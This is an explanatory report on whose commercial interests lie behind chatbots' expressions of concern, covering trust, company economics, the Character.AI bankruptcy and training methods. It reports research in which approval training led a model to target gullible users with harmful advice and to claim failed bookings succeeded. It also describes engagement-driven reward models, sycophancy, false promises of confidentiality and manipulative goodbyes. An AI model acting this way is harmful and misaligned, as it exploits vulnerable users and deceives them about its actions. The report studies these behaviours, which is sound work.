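# Whose interests stand behind a commercial chatbot's expressions of concern

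## What is at issue when a chatbot says it is worried about you?

Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce fitting replies. They often respond to users who sound distressed with expressions of concern, messages that say or imply that the chatbot is worried about the user or cares how the user is doing. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) gave six widely used chatbots the same ten prompts, including "I'm feeling lonely", and found warm, affirming language across them. Anthropic's Claude answered a lonely user with "I'm here for you" and "you matter". One researcher ran and read all sixty exchanges, so the study shows that several products use such language, but not how often users encounter it. The companies behind these products may earn more when distressed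 users stay, come back or pay, which raises the question of whose interests the expressions of concern serve.

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot at 1 a.m. that she has not slept for days. Here are four replies she might get, all beginning "I'm worried about you".

Case A: the reply urges her to log off and ring a friend.

Case B: the reply asks her to stay and keep talking.

Case C: the reply offers her a paid plan, or a sleep product whose maker has paid for the mention.

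Case D: the reply gives her the number of a crisis line, in wording that the company added to meet a legal requirement.

These cases, which later sections refer to by letter, are invented, but each resembles something in products now on sale. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has been awake for two nights, feels invincible and believes he can drive around the clock. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger, and promised an update that would explain the risk and recommend rest. The company has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option close to case A. An adult can name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if its systems and reviewers detect trouble.

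Case B resembles companion apps whose chatbots answer a goodbye with an emotional plea. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found in experiments that this tactic raised engagement at the moment of leaving. The sponsored half of case C would break OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT, which do not allow advertisements near conversations about personal or mental health. A rule on advertisements does not by itself cover an operator's recommendation of its own more expensive plan.

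The California Legislature's *SB243*, a law on companion chatbots, requires operators to maintain a protocol that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Sleeplessness alone does not trigger this duty, so we assume that the operator in case D has set a broader trigger than the law requires, perhaps out of caution.

### What the words do

"I'm worried about you" is a statement about the speaker's state. It also draws the user's attention by turning the conversation from whatever she was writing about to how she is, and it encourages her trust, because people who worry about us usually mean us well.

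Psychologists of emotion have long studied the first two of these functions together. In *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, the philosophers Díaz and Blatter start from the widely held view that an emotional expression communicates how someone feels and makes an appeal to whoever perceives it. Someone crying is asking for support, for example, and someone shouting is telling others to back off. The appeal does not by itself give anyone a reason to comply, and Díaz and Blatter ask when people do have one.

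Voicing worry about someone differs slightly from other emotional appeals, such as crying, because the speaker asks the hearer to act for the hearer's own good rather than to help the speaker. This makes the appeal harder to refuse, since refusing looks both careless about oneself and unkind to the person who worries. The appeal is also vague. "I'm worried about you" doesn't specify what the hearer should do, so the speaker has to add a request, such as to log off, stay, buy something or ring a number. The same opening can therefore lend weight to otherwise unrelated requests.

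Díaz and Blatter argue that real worry is neither necessary nor sufficient for her to have a reason to heed the appeal. A child who throws a tantrum because he cannot have sweets for dinner is truly angry, but his parents still have no good reason to serve sweets. A robot programmed to frown and then strike the nearest person may feel no anger, but anyone who sees the frown should step back. On Díaz and Blatter's account, the reasons come from whatever reliably accompanies the expression, which may be a likely behaviour, a sound evaluation of the situation, a feeling that the right response would relieve, or a goal that it would advance.

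For the sleepless woman, the evaluation matters most. A chatbot's message of worry is informative if such messages appear mainly when users are in trouble, whatever does or does not go on inside the machine, but it tells her nothing if they appear at random. Something like the random case happened in the spring of 2026, when Claude began telling users to go to sleep, sometimes three times in a night. Fortune (2026) reported that some users found the messages thoughtful, while others were annoyed because Claude often had the time wrong. One said that it told him to rest at 8:30 in the morning. These are anecdotes from Reddit, but bedtime reminders sent at the wrong time of day are poor evidence that anybody is tired. Some users guessed that Anthropic had built the reminders for their wellbeing, others that it wanted to save computing power by getting them to leave. Fortune thought neither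 likely, but the guesses show that users trying to work out what the messages meant soon considered what the company stood to gain.

Díaz and Blatter also allow that an intention to manipulate can count against responding to an expression. With a human expresser it is clear whose intention that is. A chatbot may have none in the relevant sense, and then one would have to look for it among the people who trained the model or wrote its instructions. (What makes an influence manipulative, and whether a commercial motive is enough, is a dispute for later.)

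### Why worry normally counts as evidence of goodwill

Suppose your car breaks down on an empty road with no phone signal. One stranger smiles warmly and asks in a worried tone how he can help. Another makes the same offer in a monotone with a blank face. Most people would more readily trust the first. Masotti uses this example in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* to show an inference that people make without noticing. Compassion includes some motivation to relieve another's suffering, so when someone's tone leads us to think he feels compassion, we also infer that he will probably make some effort to help us. Actors and con men can exploit this inference, but people keep making it because such deceivers are rare. Masotti points out that if most displays of compassion were false, nobody would trust people because of them.

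A chatbot's concerned tone does not show that it feels concern. Masotti assumes that present systems have no emotions, so a user who trusts a chatbot because of the emotion it displays is relying on a connection that does not exist. He calls this the Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap. In his example, Alan is struggling with his mental health and confides in an imaginary product called FriendGPT. It replies that his troubles hurt it to hear and that it will be there when he needs it, and Alan comes to trust it. FriendGPT may turn out to support him for years, but its show of compassion was no evidence that it would. It also cannot guarantee that it will be there, because its owner can alter it or shut it down. Masotti notes that users of Replika, an app that sells a personal chatbot companion, suffered real distress when its owner removed some features.

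Most philosophical accounts treat trust as more than reliance, since people can rely on a calculator without trusting it. Some say the trusted party must also act for the right reasons, others that it must treat the other's dependence on it as a reason to act as expected, and others that the two must share the relevant values. Masotti argues that current systems meet none of these conditions. In discussing shared values, he considers the chatbot's owner, and describes chatbots like Replika as machines made to maximise subscriptions so that their proprietors can profit.

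Masotti makes this remark in passing, but his argument relies heavily on it. He gives no evidence of how Replika's makers trained it, and he assumes that a company's purpose determines the character of its product. A baker who wants to make money may still bake excellent bread. Whether the same is true of chatbots depends on how closely what is profitable matches what is good for the user, and on whether the user can tell.

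His claim that displayed compassion is no evidence at all also seems too strong. If an operator has taken care that its chatbot voices worry only at real signs of danger and follows up with sensible advice, the words do indicate something, even with no feeling behind them. They indicate how the company built the product. The trouble is that she cannot see this from the words. In the language of probability, a message supports the belief that its sender means well to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

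P(message | sender means well) / P(message | sender does not)

The ratio is high between strangers on an empty road, since few people bother to fake concern there. It may be close to 1 for the opening line that all four replies share. A company could have chosen "I'm worried about you" whether it wanted the woman to sleep or wanted her subscription, and it could produce the line a million times a night at almost no cost. She can learn more from the rest of the reply.

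Some evidence suggests that people do draw the inference with machines. Masotti cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which 67% of participants attributed some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and older experiments in which people were polite to computers while denying that computers have feelings. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that knowing one is talking to a program may not stop one from responding as if to a mind. But they also review a finding that fits Masotti's picture less well. In a preregistered study, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study is correlational, and taking advice is different from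 confiding. It is safest to say that expressed concern invites trust, and that experiments are needed to show how much trust it wins and of what kind.

### The parties behind one message

A chatbot's message of worry does not have a single source in the way a friend's does. A friend who says she is worried is also the one who feels the worry and who will drive over if things get worse.

The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. Much of the caring tone can enter during training. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to shift into supportive, empathic language when someone writes that they want to hurt themselves. The operator is the company that deploys the chatbot to users and sets its instructions. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT, but many operators pay to use another company's model and add their own name, personality and prices.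 An advertiser may pay for a place in or beside the reply, and investors put up money expecting use or revenue to grow. A regulator can require certain words, as in case D, or forbid them.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm and how they "monetize user engagement". The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* asks each company what it earns from subscriptions, advertisements, in-app purchases and the use or sale of user data. It also asks who built the model and whether any third party paid for particular outputs, and it demands the company's plans for making chats longer or more frequent, including what it told investors about them. Together, the questions form a fairly complete list of the ways a commercial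 interest could influence a chatbot's messages, but they prove nothing about what any of the seven companies does.

This report uses several industry terms. Engagement is how long, how often and how much a user interacts with a product. The FTC's order requires it in minutes per session and sessions per day, at the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles, which would reveal the heaviest users that an average hides. Retention is whether a user comes back, or keeps a subscription, over time. The order's definition of chatbot output includes messages sent by other routes to bring a user back to the platform, so an "I've been thinking about you" notification would count. Upselling means moving a user to a more expensive plan or an extra purchase, as in case C. A companion app is a product sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. The FTC's "AI companion" category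 is much broader and includes general assistants that can offer emotional support, advice or entertainment. The distinction matters because a companion app sells the relationship itself, whereas a general assistant may voice concern while helping a user with a spreadsheet.

Case B plainly raises engagement that night, while Case A lowers it. Yet a woman who sleeps well and remembers that the chatbot told her to go to bed may keep her subscription for years. An operator could choose the kindest of the four replies for wholly commercial reasons. OpenAI has written of ChatGPT, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention". A company can mean that sincerely and still profit when people keep returning to its product.

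### Stakes of one's own and stakes in common

People tend to discount an appeal from someone who has nothing at stake. A colleague who begs you to join a strike is more persuasive if she will lose her pay too. The shared-stakes condition goes further and makes an emotional appeal legitimate only if whoever makes it stands to gain or lose along with the person addressed. For the woman at 1 a.m., the question is whether anyone behind the message will be worse off if she goes another night without sleep.

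*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) offers the concept of endogenous stakes for thinking about whether a chatbot itself has anything to lose. A system has such stakes when some of its internal variables matter to its continued integrity or capacity to act, when it monitors those variables over time, and when they shape its processing. A robot with a draining battery comes close. A language model doesn't qualify just by writing that it is exhausted, because it can contradict that in the next sentence without any necessary consequence, whereas a flat battery stays flat. The argument leaves open whether a text-based system could have endogenous stakes, but it rules out inferring them from what the system writes. Even if a chatbot had such stakes, they may not align with the user's interests, since a system that cared about its own continuation might have every reason to keep the user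 typing.

If the system has no stakes, we could consider the operator's stakes in revenue, reputation and legal exposure, which may align with the woman's interests or conflict with them. Doing so treats the worried message as the company's own speech, much like a hotel receptionist's scripted greeting. If we don't count the operator's stakes, there is nobody whose stakes could be shared, so every expression of concern from a chatbot fails the condition, including the one in case A that gets her to ring a friend. Both results are uncomfortable, and the condition itself may be wrong.

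Whether the system feels anything is a separate question, which remains open here. Masotti assumes that it does not, and Bhat and Long say so explicitly. Freire and colleagues find no justification for attributing a human-like mind to current systems, but they leave open whether an artificial system could have a very different kind of mind. The answer would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat chatbots. It would not settle which of the four replies the woman should act on, because an operator could instruct even a chatbot that truly worried about her to keep her talking until morning.

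## What does the company gain or lose when its chatbot expresses concern?

Whether an operator would want to keep the woman talking until morning depends on who pays for the conversation and on what terms. The operator pays for computing every time the model writes a reply, so more engagement is not always better for the company. In television, more engagement is roughly always better, because an extra hour of viewing costs the broadcaster almost nothing.

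### Flat subscriptions

In the following example all the figures are invented. A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan has a 90% chance of renewing next month. A worried message raises the chance to 92%, and the extra two percentage points are worth $0.40 to the company. But the message also draws her into a longer conversation, and she sends 40 messages that she would not otherwise have sent. The company's net gain is:

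(rise in the chance of renewal × price) − (extra messages × cost per message) + advertising income

| Cost per message | Gain from renewal | Cost of 40 messages | Advertising income | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.005 | $0.40 | $0.20 | none | +$0.20 |
| $0.02 | $0.40 | $0.80 | none | −$0.40 |
| $0.02 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $0.60 | +$0.20 |

Without advertising, the company breaks even at one cent a message. In the last row, advertisements beside the extra messages bring in 1.5 cents each, which turns the loss back into a gain.

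The table counts only next month's fee, so it understates what a renewal is worth. A subscriber who renews, and then has a 90% chance of renewing each month after that, pays ten monthly fees on average, or $200. Raising her chance of renewing by two percentage points is therefore worth about $4, before the cost of serving her. Forty messages at two cents each cost only 80 cents. A company that charges a flat fee can therefore have a good reason to voice worry, but it has no reason to want the 40 messages for their own sake. It profits most from subscribers who renew for years and write little, as a gym does from members who rarely turn up.

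Case A, where the chatbot sends the woman to bed, suits a company that charges a flat fee, because it saves computing and she may still renew. Case B costs the company money that night and is profitable only if staying up makes her more likely to renew. A flat fee also gives the company a less kind incentive, to have the chatbot use a warm phrase to end a long, expensive conversation before she has explained what is wrong. The users who suspected that Claude's bedtime reminders were meant to save computing power had this incentive in mind. Companies do track whether people come back, and OpenAI has used return rates in choosing a model, as the next section describes.

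Free users' messages cost the company money and bring in no fee, but the company can gain when those users reach a limit. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that free users can switch off advertisements in exchange for fewer messages. When they reach the limit, ChatGPT may show a banner inviting them to upgrade or turn the advertisements back on. The limit would matter more to someone in the middle of an upsetting conversation than to someone converting a recipe to metric, and a worried message from the chatbot that kept her typing would bring her to it sooner. Any operator that limits a free service and sells more of it has an incentive to bring users to the limit, though nothing suggests that OpenAI designed its limit with distressed people in mind.

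### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below replies on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan, but not on more expensive plans or in accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

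Income from ChatGPT ads has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion a year at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that in early December Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put it at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. These annualised rates scale up a recent period to a full year, and the latest one follows the Cyber Monday shopping peak.

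$3 billion spread over the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week comes to $2.50 per person per year, though that average includes many people who never see an advertisement. A year on the hypothetical $20-a-month plan brings in $240. For now, OpenAI has far more to gain by moving a user to a paid plan than by showing her a few more advertisements. The 1.5 cents per message in the table is probably too high.

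How advertisers pay also affects how much the company earns from longer conversations. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, note that OpenAI sells advertisements both per thousand showings and per click. Each further reply is another place for an advertisement, so a longer conversation directly earns more from advertisers who pay for showings. It earns more from those who pay per click only if someone clicks.

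In the sleepless woman's case, though, ChatGPT's ban on advertisements near conversations about health reverses the usual incentive. If OpenAI's systems classify her conversation as health-related, the company earns nothing from advertisers however long she talks. OpenAI could even lose an advertisement if a message of concern turned the conversation from her holiday plans to her state of mind. The rule could change, because OpenAI said at launch that it applied "during our test", although the current help page sets no time limit.

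The company still has an indirect interest, because a woman who feels looked after may come back next week to plan the holiday. If she has left personalisation on, OpenAI may also use her past chats and ChatGPT's stored memories of her to choose the advertisements she sees then. OpenAI promises on its help page that advertisers never receive her conversations, but does not say whether it ignores conversations about mental health when choosing advertisements.

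Other companies have made different choices, according to the official documents that Qiu and Mei compared as of May 2026. Microsoft places advertisements below the replies of its assistant, Copilot, and uses the whole conversation to select them. Meta may use what people tell its AI to personalise advertisements on its other platforms, so it can earn money from what users confide without showing advertisements in the chat. Anthropic has said that Claude will stay free of advertising. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product that auctions space inside the generated text. As far as the public record shows, advertisers cannot yet buy the sponsored reply in case C through such an auction.

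Advertising also affects who has access to a chatbot. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a company without rivals that offers plans that differ in response quality, amount of advertising and price. In the model, better replies cost more to compute, and users differ in how much they value quality, but the company cannot tell who values it most. Advertising makes the service less useful to users because they trust it less or tell it less, while better service makes each advertisement worth more.

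Suppose first that the company sells only subscriptions. It could improve its cheapest plan to attract users who value quality little, but people on more expensive plans might then switch down, and it would have to cut prices to keep them. Ji and colleagues subtract this loss from a user's own valuation, θ, to get what economists call her virtual value:

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

Here F(θ) is the share of users whose valuation is θ or lower, and f(θ) is the density of users at θ. The company offers nothing useful to users whose virtual value, v(θ), is negative. For example, if valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, v(θ) equals 2θ − 1, so the half of users with valuations below 1/2 get nothing useful.

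Advertising income can make it worthwhile for the company to serve some people it otherwise wouldn't, but other users lose. Middle-tier plans with some advertising become worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. Because those plans are now less tempting, the company can charge ad-free subscribers more for the same service. A moderate cap on advertising can leave users better off in total than either a ban or no limit. When computing gets cheaper, the company shows fewer ads on the middle-tier plans, but its total advertising income can still rise because better service makes the remaining ads more valuable.

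The model has no term for emotional tone or time spent talking, so it doesn't predict how often a chatbot will express concern. It also assumes that better service raises advertising returns, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge nobody has measured directly. It is relevant here because advertising may be the only reason a lonely person who would never pay $20 has a chatbot to confide in. She may also have the most to lose from advertising, since confiding takes more trust than asking for a recipe. In a survey that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% of 1,000 American users of AI assistants said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation.

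### Purchases, metered use and contracts

When a company relies on in-app purchases, its income doesn't depend on how long users chat. One sale in a tender moment can be worth more than hours of chat, so the company cares about when the user is most willing to buy. If the chatbot expresses concern before an offer, as in case C, the company benefits from the timing and gains nothing from the rest of the night's chat. Companion apps are a growing market for such sales. They earned $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

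The interests of developer and operator can conflict when the operator pays for a model by usage. OpenAI lists usage-based access for other companies' software among its main sources of income, along with advertising, subscriptions and business contracts. If an operator builds a companion app on such a model and charges its own users a flat fee, it must pay the developer for the 40 extra messages in the example without earning anything more from the user. A developer could therefore profit when its model is talkative and expresses concern, even if its business customers would prefer shorter conversations. When the user herself pays by the message or the minute, nothing offsets the incentive to keep her talking, as long as the price exceeds the cost of computing.

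Employers and health services pay for chatbots that other people use, so what the company gains from expressing concern depends on how the buyer measures success. If an employer renews the contract because its staff use the chatbot often, the company profits from concern that brings them back. If a health service pays for each patient who recovers, the company does best when the patient gets better and stops using the chatbot. A buyer may also want things that the user does not, such as an employee's quick return to work. Whether such a contract makes the chatbot's concern more trustworthy therefore depends on its terms, which the user will seldom have read.

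### Two hours a day and still bankrupt

Character.AI, an app on which people talk with AI characters, shows that a chatbot can be heavily used and still lose money. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company reorganise or sell its assets under a court's supervision. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, submitted a sworn declaration about its finances. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that the app had about 12 million active users a month, who spent on average about 120 minutes a day on it.

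In August 2026 the company took in $5.3 million, $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, but it was still losing $8–9 million a month. PYMNTS reports that it spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or about $7 million a month, which is more than its August revenue. Per active user, that is roughly 58 cents a month for computing against 44 cents of revenue. If the two-hour daily average holds all month, the company earned those 44 cents from 60 hours of conversation.

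These figures do not give the cost of a message, since the computing bill may include training models as well as running them. Computing made up 45% of costs, and the company also had salaries and lawyers to pay. But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself said the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal troubles.

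Koebler's title generalises too far, because the result depends on prices. An operator with cheaper computing or better-paying advertisers might profit from the same two hours. Character.AI tried to become such an operator. It moved to cheaper chips and stopped developing its own models from scratch, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its computing costs fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. A company in that position increasingly needs to earn money from each conversation, including those in which a user says she is lonely.

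### What users confide

When a chatbot tells a user it is worried about her, she may well explain what is wrong. The company can use her explanation to choose advertisements or improve the model, and if the company is sold, the new owner can acquire the explanation too.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, wrote to the judge in the Character.AI case in November about how sensitive the app's chats were. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) describes the letter, which lists family troubles, mental health, medical conditions and money worries among the things users disclose. In the group's tests, the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters all told a researcher that the conversation was confidential. One reply promised that anything she shared "stays just between you and me". The group warns that data brokers and advertising companies could exploit the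 chats. It gives no evidence in the letter that any have done so, but its tests show characters encouraging users to confide in them with a promise they had no power to keep.

By then the sale of the chats was in dispute. The US Trustee (the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies), 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to appoint an ombudsman for users' privacy. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not insist, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

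In mid-November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, agreed to pay $10 million for the app and its data. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent from users, and that its promises about the chats' privacy were to end once the sale closed. Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made the company disclose that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bidder. The attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts in the data, including 2.1 million minors' accounts.

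Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December. Character.AI values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International puts the cash portion at $24.7 million (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, 2026). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says that chats will move with the platform so people can keep using their accounts, and that under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

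The cash comes to little more than a dollar for each American account, and it pays for the brand, the apps and the AI models as well as the chats. That price gives little reason to think a stranger's confidences are worth much on their own. They may be worth more to an operator that can keep the conversation going, because a chatbot that remembers someone's troubles is harder to leave. The sale also complicates the question of whose interests stand behind a worried message. A user may have confided in a character in 2024, when its owners hoped to build a large business, and different owners may decide in 2027 what to do with what she told it.

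### Concern as protection for the company

Some of a company's reasons for voicing concern come from legal risk rather than sales. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families sued Character.AI over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. The company settled several such cases in early 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names both the company and its two founders as defendants. Legal risk also lowered the value of the business. According to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026), the company's bankers approached 28 potential buyers before the bankruptcy and received only one offer, which proved unusable. The bankers blamed the lawsuits and regulators for scaring others away.

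Such pressure can matter more to a company than engagement. From October 2025 Character.AI restricted open-ended chats for users under 18 and eventually ended them, giving up the attention of a group that had made the app popular.

It can also produce concern that protects the company more than it helps the user. Consider an operator deciding when to send a crisis message like the one in case D. Let p be the chance that a conversation will lead to a lawsuit that the message would have averted, L the cost of that lawsuit, and c the cost of sending the message. If the operator thinks only of liability, it should send the message whenever

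p × L > c

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lawsuit costs $5 million and a message costs one cent. The operator should send the message if the chance that it prevents a lawsuit is more than two in a billion. If one recipient in a thousand took offence and cancelled a $20 plan, the cost per message would rise to three cents and the threshold to six in a billion. By this calculation, almost anyone who sounds unhappy should get the number of a crisis line. But a user who gets it whenever she complains about her boss learns nothing from it and may ignore it when she needs it.

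Liability affects what the message contains as well as how often it appears. A standard paragraph with a phone number is easy to show to a court. It is harder to prove that a chatbot asked a good question or noticed that someone had stopped mentioning her sister. A more probing conversation also gives the chatbot more chances to say something a lawyer could quote later, so the operator may prefer the standard paragraph even where the conversation would do more good. The operator might also have the chatbot end the exchange there, which limits the company's exposure but leaves the user alone with a number she may not call.

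Still, a message sent for defensive reasons can be useful, since the woman in case D may ring the crisis line and get help. Fear of lawsuits may even be the only reason a careless company builds safeguards. But legal pressure works slowly, while an operator can see within a month whether worried messages raise renewals. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI character, died by suicide in 2024, and the company did not settle the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and self-harm until 2026.

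## How do a company's commercial goals reach the chatbot's words?

Nobody at the company types the chatbot's replies, so an operator that sees worried messages raise renewals has to get more of them some other way. Its goals can reach the wording by four routes. The developer can train the model on signs that users liked a reply or kept talking after it. The company can build several versions of a model and release the one that brings most people back. The operator can write instructions that the model receives before every conversation. It can also program messages to go out at set moments, such as an "I miss you" notification after a week of silence. Somebody has to decide on an instruction or a notification, but training and version-testing can produce clinging or flattering concern that nobody at the company asked for.

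### Training on what users like

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then train it on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning). In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to write more replies like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combines several such ratings, called reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

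Suppose one of the training signals is the thumbs-up button, and a few of the model's replies to lonely users happen to include the words "I worry about you when you go quiet". If 6% of the people who get those replies press the button, compared with 5% of those who get plainer replies, training will make the phrase more common, even if the developer doesn't know it exists.

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that act as friends or mentors, published an unusually frank account of optimising for engagement. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from 50 million partial conversations on the app. For each chatbot reply, they recorded whether the user went on to send at least K more messages, where K was usually one or two. They then trained a small second model, called a reward model, to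 estimate this chance for any new reply r:

R(r) = P(user sends at least K more messages | r and the conversation so far)

At each turn the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score, R. This method filters the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot, but Irvine and colleagues saw it as a first step towards training the chatbot on the same score.

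They also tried a reward model that predicted whether the user would leave a reply alone instead of pressing the button for a different one, and a third that predicted both things together. In a 30-day test on new users, they compared each with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
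| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies to keep people typing lengthened conversations the most but was the least effective way to bring people back. An operator that charges a flat fee wants renewals more than messages, so it would do better to avoid replies that users reject. Other versions of the system made conversations up to 70% longer.

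Irvine and colleagues did not measure how users fared or analyse what the winning replies had in common, so their results don't show whether those replies voiced more concern. Their write-up is also rough, with a few figures still blank. Some evidence from a different set of chats suggests which replies such a system might favour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat histories of people who talked with chatbots often and at length. It reports that the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average after a message of romantic interest from either side, and more than 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience.

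These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may both prompt such messages and write more. But a reward model like Chai's also relies on correlations, so it could give such messages high scores even if they had not caused anyone to stay.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when training rewards it for users' approval. They started with a small open model, already safety-trained by its developer, and used other language models to simulate users who rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, modelled on therapy, the simulated users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging such wishes.

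Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users respond this way. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, and the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. The result held even when the descriptions left out the hints of gullibility.

When Williams and colleagues let the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. They note that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. The finding still matters for expressions of concern, because training for approval alone was enough to make the model cite the user's wellbeing while giving harmful advice.

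The problem was hard to detect and to fix. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a ticket-booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

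The experiment involved no real users and used models that are now old and small. It shows that approval training can teach a model to exploit a vulnerable minority if that minority rewards the behavior. It does not estimate how many real people would reward it.

Researchers also disagree about how much of chatbots' flattery comes from preference training, the stage that teaches a model to favour the replies that people or other raters prefer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, through three open models whose developers had released copies from each stage. They ran three tests on each model. In all nine comparisons, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine,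 by 4.2 percentage points on average.

One of the tests counts replies that validate the user emotionally, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise. Models trained only to predict text scored between 41% and 53%, and after fine-tuning on example replies they scored between 74% and 84%. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more responsible for these replies than users' preferences. If so, a developer can make a chatbot sound warm by choosing warm examples, before any customer has reacted to it.

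Their models are research releases with at most 8 billion parameters, and the preference training they studied compared preferred replies with rejected ones. They did not test what happens when a company adds reactions from users of a live product to the training, as OpenAI did in 2025.

### Choosing between versions: GPT-4o in April 2025

In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares what they do. Suppose 100,000 people get each of two chatbots, identical except that the second is slightly clingier when someone sounds sad. The next day, 40,000 of the first group return and 40,500 of the second. If both versions were equally good at bringing people back, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The company therefore has good reason to think the second version brings more people back, though the test doesn't measure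 why they came back or how they slept.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They trace the company's interest in usage figures to early 2023, when it hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, told them this was controversial among colleagues who did not see why usage should matter. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the company.

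That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those out on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily.

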